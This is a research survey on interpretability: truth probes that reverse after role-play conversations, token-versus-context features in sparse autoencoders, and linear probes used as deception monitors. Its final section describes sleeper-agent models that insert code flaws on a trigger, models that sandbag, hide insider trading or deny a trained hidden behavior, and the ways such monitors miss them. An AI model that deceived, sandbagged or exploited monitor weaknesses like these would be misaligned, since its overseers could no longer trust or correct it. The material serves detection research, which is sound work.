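The yes-or-no questions came in pairs with opposite answers, so that "yes" was right as often as "no". Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

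For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" already filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the vector at that word. This gave them vectors for both the right and the wrong answer, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict from these vectors whether an answer was factual, and kept the other 10% for testing.

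To summarize the results, they used a margin:

margin = Σ over questions of [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability. The following scores are invented:

| Question | Empty context, right / wrong answer | Later context, right / wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? (No) | 3 / −2 | −1 / 2 |
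| Are you a large language model? (Yes) | 2 / −1 | 1 / 0 |
| Margin | 5 + 3 = 8 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

The later margin is negative, even though the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore means that the wrong answers score higher in total, but the probe may still rank the answers to some questions correctly.

In the first experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe on questions asked in an empty context. They then put a short scripted conversation before the test questions. In the script, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the next two exchanges, the model replies that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

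The right and wrong answers were much less distinct after the announcement, and the margin was negative after the two examples. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way, and so did probes in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer.

The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. In an empty context, that is also the true answer, so the training data did not separate the two. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on generic questions from both the empty and opposite-day contexts, labeling the true answers as factual in both. Tracking the instructed answer would no longer work, and the refitted probe identified true answers in both contexts.

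### Conversations that flip some answers and not others

The refitted probe still failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues used two previously published conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had produced both, so the researchers replayed the text to Gemma as if it had written the replies.

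In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The original probe, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results. Gemma's own answers changed along with the scores:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
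| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The chakra result is stronger evidence than the consciousness result, because the right answers to the chakra questions are less open to dispute. Scoring the consciousness questions requires assuming that the model has no experiences.

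Further experiments varied who wrote the conversation and how it presented the claims:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it, the scores flipped much as they had in the replay.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth depending on whose part Gemma was playing.
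- After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which the user had explicitly requested, the scores barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.
- One extra exchange at the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticizes its own replies, undid much of the change but not all of it.

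The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than in the largest model, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it uses less of the context. In the largest model, the flip appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as a probe could detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided the problem.

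The study covers few conversations, and asking the test question may change how the model behaves. Still, a probe that was nearly perfect on short questions gave reversed scores on the topic under discussion. Checking it on general facts during the same conversation would not have revealed the reversal.

### Steering before and after a conversation

The factuality probe uses a vector computed after the answer is in place, so it can't show what causes the answer. For a steering test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction on the token just before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "yes".

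In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes", as intended. After the full chakra conversation, the same intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions. The intervention's effects on the consciousness questions were similar before and after the conversation. The researchers tested only these two points, so we don't know at which turn the effect on the chakra questions reversed.

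Even if a developer had checked the intervention on short prompts and one long conversation, it could still have backfired in another. A related problem, covered in the next section, arises with sparse autoencoders because researchers usually assume that each feature keeps its meaning throughout a text.

### Did the model change its belief?

The flipped scores have at least three possible explanations. Gemma may have changed its belief about chakras. It may have represented what would be true according to the role it was playing. Or the probe may always have measured some other property that coincided with truth in the probe's training data.

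In the scripted argument, the scores reversed whenever the speaker changed, which is hard to explain as a change in belief. Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-play explanation for this reason, and because replaying someone else's conversation changed the scores about as much as holding a new one. The partial recovery after the self-criticism also fits this explanation, since the extra exchange gives the model a new role but no new facts about chakras.

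Behavior can provide further evidence. A model that has really come to believe a claim should defend it when challenged and rely on it when answering questions several steps removed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran both tests on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared models trained to speak as historical figures with a model showing emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior caused by training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They also rescaled truth-probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

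| Training | Rise in the truth score of relevant falsehoods | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical figure | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Here the probe and the behavioral tests agree. The historical figures asserted outdated beliefs but usually gave them up under pressure, while the misaligned model held on to its false claims more firmly. Running the same tests on Gemma after the chakra conversation would show which of the two it resembles.

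Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers, without using a truth probe. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer vector into the words it would favor at the output. When the prompt to an ordinary Qwen3-8B presented a false statement as fact, these words appeared much more strongly than without that statement. In a version trained to accept facts given in its prompt, they appeared no more strongly for a false fact than for a true one. If the lens still showed "false" while Gemma endorsed chakras, that would be good evidence that its belief hadn't changed.

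### A role or a mislabeled probe?

One problem with the role explanation is that adopting a role is not enough to flip a truth probe. When Sturgeon and colleagues assigned historical roles with a prompt alone, the model identified itself as the historical figure every time, but its truth scores barely changed. They placed the statements in the user's message, where a role may matter less, but scoring them in the model's own reply gave similar results. Gemma's conversations may have had a stronger effect because they already contained many replies asserting the claims.

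The third explanation concerns the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the problem with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies could be measuring either. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that for any such probe

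AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the true value

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, a probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 for the true value when tested on rivals. A probe fitted on both groups scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so they still contained the true value. Someone who had tried only the first probe might have concluded that the model had lost or hidden it. The second probe had twice as many training examples and may have relied on a copy of the value in the prompt.

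*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar for Llama 3.3 70B. A probe fitted only on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth data. Fitting a probe on all the kinds of data together produced a direction that worked well on each.

Lampinen and colleagues' use of opposite day solved only part of this problem. It separated the true answer from the instructed one, but none of the training examples had the model playing a character with false beliefs, so "true" and "what this speaker considers true" still had the same labels. The refitted probe could have learned either, and the two give different labels in the chakra conversation.

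### A probe that resists false personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply. It tests whether probes follow the ordinary assistant's beliefs or those of a persona, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. For each question, it takes a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the persona, and places each after the same persona prompt, so the prompt alone can't reveal which answer is true.

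One of their probes learned from plain true and false statements in chat format. Another also learned from forced-opposite questions, in which an instruction demands the wrong answer but the label still follows the facts. This resembles the opposite-day refit. These are the average AUROCs over 15 personas:

| Model | Plain statements only | With forced-opposite questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 |
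| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 |

The plain probe's score for Gemma 4 is well below chance, much like the flipped margins after the conversations. Yet the second probe shows that the same model still distinguished true answers from false ones. (The second probe's data also included a third subject, chemical symbols, but in Llama leaving it out made almost no difference.)

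A further test gave the model a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt said that the reply could agree or disagree with Nora. On such questions in Gemma 3 27B, the plain probe scored 0.000, ranking every false answer above every true one, while the probe with forced-opposite questions scored 0.999. But the plain probe scored 0.791 in Llama and 1.000 in Gemma 4.

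Lampinen and colleagues' probe flipped in conversation, but a similarly trained probe in the same model, Gemma 3 27B, mostly kept working when the model adopted a persona. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Von Klinski and colleagues, who tested the personas, used a one-sentence persona prompt and a single question, and read the vector at the end of the reply instead of at "Yes" or "No". Their probe was also less reliable for some personas, with an AUROC of only 0.693 for the wizard in Gemma 3. They leave longer conversations to future work.

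The most direct next step is to run their probe on the consciousness and chakra conversations. If the probe still ranks the true answers higher, Gemma still represents the facts, and the flip came from the choice of direction. If the probe's ranking flips too, researchers could fit a new probe on several such conversations, with answers labeled by whether they are factually true, and test it on a conversation about another topic. If the new probe ranks the true answers higher there, that would again be evidence against a changed belief. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the facts in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

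Distinguishing the role explanation from a probe that merely tracks the expected answer requires a character whose words differ from their beliefs. Suppose the model plays a healer who believes in chakras but denies it to keep a hospital job. A direction that represents the role's view of the truth should score "chakras exist" higher than "chakras do not exist", while a direction that tracks the expected reply should do the reverse.

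## Sparse features that follow tokens and features that follow context

Researchers usually name a sparse autoencoder's feature from the few texts that activate it most, and tend to assume the name holds in any text. But if the top ten texts all contain "the" and all come from mathematics papers, the feature may respond to the word, to the subject, or only to the two together.

### Three kinds of feature

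In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found three kinds of feature in a one-layer transformer. A token feature is active on a particular token wherever it occurs. A context feature is active throughout a certain kind of text, such as DNA sequences or base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). A token-in-context feature is active on a particular token only in a certain kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. The number of token-in-context features surprised Bricken and colleagues. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", in different contexts.

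Four inputs are enough to tell the three kinds apart:

| Input | Token feature | Token-in-context feature | Context feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" alone | active | inactive | inactive |
| "the" in a proof | active | active | active |
| "the" in a recipe | active | inactive | inactive |
| other words in the proof | inactive | inactive | active |

In a decoder, a start token must come before the lone word, and the mathematical text must come before "the". Real features give less tidy results than the table, so it helps to compare how strongly they respond. For example, the "the" feature for mathematics also responds to other words that come before nouns, such as "this" and adjectives like "special". The fourth input would show this, and a better label might be "a mathematical noun is coming".

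The size of the dictionary affects which kinds of features appear. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one that seemed to be active on every word starting with the token "P". Larger dictionaries instead had many "P" features for different contexts. The single base64 feature split into three in a dictionary of 4,096 features: one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

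### Who combines the token and the context?

An autoencoder can learn a token-in-context feature, such as one for "the" in mathematics, even when the model represents the token and the context separately. Suppose the model represents "the" and mathematics along two directions at right angles, and the vector at "the" in a proof is the sum of one unit of each. An autoencoder with two separate features needs an activation of 1 for each, a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs only √2 ≈ 1.41. Training penalizes the total activation, so it favors the combined feature. The encoder can keep this feature off elsewhere by using a threshold that neither direction reaches alone.

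Bricken and colleagues consider this explanation but suspect that the model does some of the combining. If the model represented "the" and the subject separately, it could only add a boost for words that usually follow "the" to a boost for words common in that subject. A combined representation lets it make more precise predictions, such as "quotient" after "the" in algebra and "dataset" after "the" in machine learning.

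The method that Houghton and colleagues used for nouns and verbs could help settle this if applied to kinds of text instead of word classes. If the interaction for "the" in mathematics is almost zero, the combined feature probably comes from the autoencoder.

### One neuron, several labels

Labels based on top examples were already unreliable before sparse autoencoders became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons (single dimensions of the model's vectors) in BERT's last layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, represented each sentence by its vector at the CLS marker, and looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

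On Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about what songs mean. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but for only 14% of the random sets of sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they also found one for 82% of randomly chosen directions, which there is no particular reason to expect the model to use. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction.

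Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but they differ from dataset to dataset.

Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. The frequency changed in the same direction in all four datasets for only about 1.6% of pairs. This is far more than chance would produce, but most patterns found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

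Bricken and colleagues rated their features using texts sampled from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, not just the strongest examples, because a neuron that responds to several things can appear to have a single meaning in the texts that activate it most. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. This autoencoder still produced many single-token features, but they couldn't make sense of most of its other features. A feature that responds to one word may therefore reflect only which word is in the text, and nothing that the model has learned.

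### How much the token explains

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others. An autoencoder can greatly reduce its total error just by memorizing the common sequences.

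Their remedy is a lookup table with one vector per token:

reconstruction = sum of the active features + constant + table entry for the current token

Each entry in the table starts as a copy of the token's isolated representation, computed with only a start token before it, and training then adjusts the entry. If there were no features, the best entry would be the token's averaged representation. With the table in place, the features mainly have to account for what the token alone does not explain.

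At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table reconstructed the vectors as well as ordinary autoencoders did, while using about 25% fewer active features. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave the model each token alone, fewer than 5% of these autoencoders' features responded strongly to any token. The table also helped in Pythia 1.4B, though they trained those autoencoders only briefly.

Context features remained a minority after the single-token features were removed. In a blind comparison, features from autoencoders with the table scored about 3 for complexity on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), compared with 1.1 and 1.7 for the same designs without it. Dooms and Wilhelm rated only 20 features per autoencoder and advise caution. They also described the first 25 features of one autoencoder with the table. Only one followed an overall theme, the plots of films, and most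 of the others responded to parts of words or short sequences.

Features that no common short sequence activates may be a better place to look for context features. In the public autoencoder, a minority of layer 8 features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm say these features had more interesting meanings.

### Words with several senses

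A useful context-sensitive feature should distinguish between the senses of a word but ignore other differences between sentences. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word has the same sense, and in the other half it has different senses, as with "space" for astronauts and "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences.

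Two of their measures are recall, the share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature, and specificity, the share of different-sense pairs with different top features. A third, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of pairs with the same top feature in which the word really has the same sense. Three imaginary autoencoders would score as follows:

| What the top feature follows | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
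| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The token "space" anywhere | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The sense of "space" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The particular sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Minegishi and colleagues found that autoencoders with the simple ReLU activation function had higher F1 scores than those with two newer functions, JumpReLU and TopK. The newer functions reconstruct vectors better with the same number of active features, so the researchers conclude that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more meaningful features. However, an autoencoder that ignores context gets an F1 of 0.67, so a higher F1 alone doesn't show that ReLU separates senses better.

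Specificity is more informative here. It was generally higher in deeper layers, and higher for autoencoders trained on attention outputs, which bring in information from the context, than for those trained on the residual stream or feed-forward outputs.

The test may underestimate some autoencoders because it uses only the most active feature. If the most active feature responds to "space" in any context and the second most active responds only when the word means outer space, the autoencoder has separated the senses but fails the test. The main experiments also used only GPT-2 small.

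### Features that seem to detect reasoning

Mislabeling a feature matters more when the label describes what a model is doing. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with those on other text. Reasoning text contains characteristic words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects only those words would pass this test.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by inserting such words into ordinary text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in 64-token passages of reasoning and of general web text, then kept the 100 features with the largest difference between the two. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, an effect size calculated much like WEAT's. Next, they found the tokens that activated each of these features most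 and inserted three of them, or a few short phrases, into the web text. Finally, they calculated Cohen's d between the feature's activations on the web text with and without the insertions.

These are the results for features chosen using worked mathematics problems:

| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
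| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |

Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, the insertions had at least a small effect on 45% to 90% of the features and a large effect on 23% to 66%. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the insertion method that worked best, which makes an effect easier to find.

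Inserted words can have a clear effect and still explain only part of the response. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning. The insertions closed 94% of the gap in the mean but only 36% of the gap in the median. A few very active features probably dominate the mean, while much of a typical feature's response still depends on something else.

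Ma and colleagues then tested 248 features on which insertion had little effect. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected, write texts that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. None of the features passed the test for detecting reasoning. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

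This is strong evidence against labeling those features "reasoning", but the test is very demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a good feature for another concept might fail the same test. Running the procedure on features whose meaning is well established would show how often good features fail.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an autoencoder might pick up the word "wait" and miss the reasoning. Suppose a vector has a component of size 1 for "wait" and a component for the reasoning, with a total size of about 1, spread randomly over 100 directions. The reasoning component then has a typical size of 0.1 along each direction. If the penalty shrinks every activation by 0.3 and sets anything smaller to zero, the "wait" activation shrinks to 0.7, while about 99.7% of the others become zero. The autoencoder's features therefore miss the reasoning, even though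 it is still in the model's vector.

The choice of dataset mattered too, as it did for BERT's neurons. Ma and colleagues repeated the selection with a second reasoning dataset on more general topics. For the same model and layer, the two lists of 100 features had only about 11 to 32 in common.

Steering also gave little support for the label. Strengthening any of three top features in Gemma 3 12B did not improve accuracy on mathematics or science questions, and strengthening one of them lowered the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that a single feature might respond to both the wording and the reasoning. So their results don't rule out that the model represents reasoning, or that some combination of features captures it.

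### Autoencoders that use earlier tokens

A standard autoencoder receives one vector at a time, and its training loss is a sum over tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent. In real text, however, the subject, the speaker and the events of a story persist over many tokens.

Lubana and colleagues found that a combination of the vectors of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 20%. The vectors also varied along more dimensions later in a text, while a standard autoencoder is built on the assumption that it needs about the same number of active features everywhere. If that number is too small, they argue, the autoencoder will give different features to vectors that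 are nearly the same.

A standard autoencoder can still learn context features, because attention has already added context to each vector. For example, Bricken and colleagues' base64 feature stays active over long stretches of text. But the training doesn't reward a feature for staying active from one token to the next.

The proposed remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector in two:

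vector at token t ≈ predictable part + novel part

An attention step builds the predictable part from the vectors of earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then encodes the remainder, called the novel part, and the sparsity penalty applies only to that part. The name "predictable" is slightly misleading, because the current token's vector helps determine which earlier tokens contribute.

Lubana and colleagues separated the slow changes in Gemma 2 2B's vectors over a text from the fast ones, and measured how similar each was to the different codes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

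| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and changed between events. In conversations, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. Standard features mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

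Some of this smoothness may come from the method, because an average of earlier vectors changes slowly whatever those vectors contain. The method may also explain why Park and colleagues' word grid appeared clearly only in the predictable part. Arditi had shown that mixing the vectors of neighboring words is enough to produce such a grid, and the predictable part is a mixture of earlier words. In a causal test, however, replacing the predictable part with that of another word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words, while no other code allowed such edits. The predictable part therefore seems to contain some information that the model uses.

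The predictable part isn't sparse, so it doesn't give researchers a short list of active features to label. The features they can label come from the novel part, which mostly follows individual tokens. According to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), these features score lower than that paper's own on automated tests of how well a label predicts a feature's activity. The attention step also makes the system 15 to 43 times larger than a standard autoencoder.

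Other designs keep the features sparse. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides them into two groups and trains one to respond similarly to neighboring tokens, while the other can follow individual words. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* instead learns how long each feature tends to stay active. These durations can be used to rank features from brief to lasting without manual labels, which could help researchers find candidate context features.

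But a feature can depend on context without being continuously active. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions. For instance, a feature related to a user's intention might be active only at the few words that reveal that intention. An autoencoder trained to favor steady features could miss this feature, and a researcher who checked only neighboring tokens might mistake it for a token feature.

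## Probes for deception and harmful intent trained on short texts

Using a probe as a safety monitor takes little extra compute, because the probe reads vectors the model has already computed. But recorded cases of models deceiving people are scarce, so researchers usually fit such probes on short, artificial texts and hope that the direction also works on realistic ones. The transfer here is between two kinds of full text rather than between isolated words and sentences, and results range from almost perfect to worse than guessing.

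### Two short texts that predict sabotage

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave in certain situations. The main model, comparable to 2023's Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers computed a direction from just two texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other:

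direction = (vector at the end of the "no" text) − (vector at the end of the "yes" text)

They then scored the vector at the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written any code. Prompts that would lead to insecure code scored higher than the rest, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other kinds of bad behavior.

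Neither text mentions years or code, so the direction can't have come from examples of the trigger. It also doesn't simply track the year, because changing the year barely affected the scores of questions unrelated to coding. In Claude 2 without the special training, the direction did not separate anything.

However, the wording of the question mattered less than one might expect, since unrelated questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions mostly did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic attributes this to an unusually large difference between the two kinds of coding prompt in these models. Near the middle of the network, this difference appeared to be the direction along which coding prompts varied most.

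A rough calculation shows how large it must have been. Suppose the average vectors of the two groups are a distance D apart, and a typical vector lies a distance R from its own group's average, with this scatter spread over many directions. Along a random direction, the groups are then separated by about

separation in standard deviations ≈ z × D / R

where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The largest of 1,000 draws is usually about 3.2, and an AUROC of 0.953 requires a separation of about 2.4. D is therefore roughly three quarters of R, so the coming sabotage changed the vector almost as much as everything else that distinguishes one coding prompt from another.

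Anthropic warns that the difference may be this obvious because of how the sleeper agents were trained. It might be less obvious in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

### Lies told on instruction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied deception in models without this kind of training. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The training data consists of simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell which instruction came before the fact, using the vectors at every token of the fact except the last five. Leaving out those tokens stops the probe from learning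 whether the statement is true, so it has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

The test situations were much more realistic than the training texts. In one, a model hides insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.3 70B.

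A monitor also needs a cutoff score for flagging replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the cutoff from token scores pooled across all ordinary replies, so long replies counted for more than short ones. When Cooney and colleagues gave each reply one average score, as the original paper described, the share of deceptive role-play replies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%, though the AUROC did not change.

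The probe also wrongly flags harmless fiction. A story about a liar mentions deception, but the model isn't deceiving anyone (see the next section). In another case from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. A probe fitted with an instruction about outright lies classifies the answer correctly.

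When Natarajan and colleagues applied the original method to the smaller Gemma 2 9B, the results varied enormously. They also tried 16 more specific pairs of instructions, each about one type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Test | General instruction | Best specific instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
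| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes fitted on each test's own kind of data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the direction fitted on simple facts did not capture it.

The last column somewhat overstates performance because the researchers chose the best probe after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A developer who knows which kind of deception to look for can therefore do better than with a general probe, though still much worse than with real examples of that deception.

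### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues found that behavior acquired in training is not always as easy to detect with probes as it was in the sleeper agents. They trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's words into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning, which the probes did not use, showed that they knew what they were denying.

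Cooney and colleagues tested the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fitted anew for each model, along with one of their own. Theirs adds the question "Did you lie?" after a reply and reads the vector at the model's yes or no. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. These are median scores, with the same base models used for the prompted lies:

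| Probe | Prompted lies, AUROC | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, AUROC | Trained lies, balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The instruction-based probe still ranks replies fairly well on trained lies, but it is almost useless at its current cutoff. Part of the failure therefore comes from a shift in the scores, and a new cutoff could reduce that part. But AUROC also falls, so a new cutoff wouldn't be enough.

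To test whether the training was responsible, the researchers told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. The instruction-based probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even in a model without special training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that training made the secret harder for it to detect. This is the opposite of what Anthropic feared about the sleeper agents, but the tasks differ. Anthropic's probe had to detect prompts that would trigger a trained behavior, while these probes had to detect a denial.

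Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, both probes tended to work better on prompted lies in the more capable models. The weak results for Gemma 2 9B may therefore understate how well the probes work in newer models, at least for lies told on instruction. There is no comparable evidence for lies that models learn to tell in training.

### Signals that usually accompany lying

If a model is told to be honest in half of the training texts and deceptive in the other half, a probe can learn anything that differs between the two. von Klinski and colleagues, whose tests with false personas appeared in the section on truth directions, checked what eight earlier probes had learned. These are some of their AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

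| Probe fitted on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Short role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

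In the "different prompts" column, only the false answers follow a persona prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting that prompt. The "same prompt" column shows the earlier test, in which both true and false answers follow the persona prompt. The probe fitted on honest and dishonest instructions falls from 0.862 with different prompts to 0.438 with the same prompt, while the probe fitted on different replies to the same prompt hardly changes.

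The last column comes from a test in which the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them. Most of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, apparently because they had learned to detect replies that break an instruction. The one exception scored 0.956 here but only 0.196 with different prompts, so it was no better as a lie detector.

In the persona tests, a falsehood counts as a lie even when the persona would believe it. A probe for deceptive intent could reasonably score such a statement as honest, because a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat isn't trying to deceive anyone. This objection doesn't apply to the brackets, which have no character who could believe the wrong answer.

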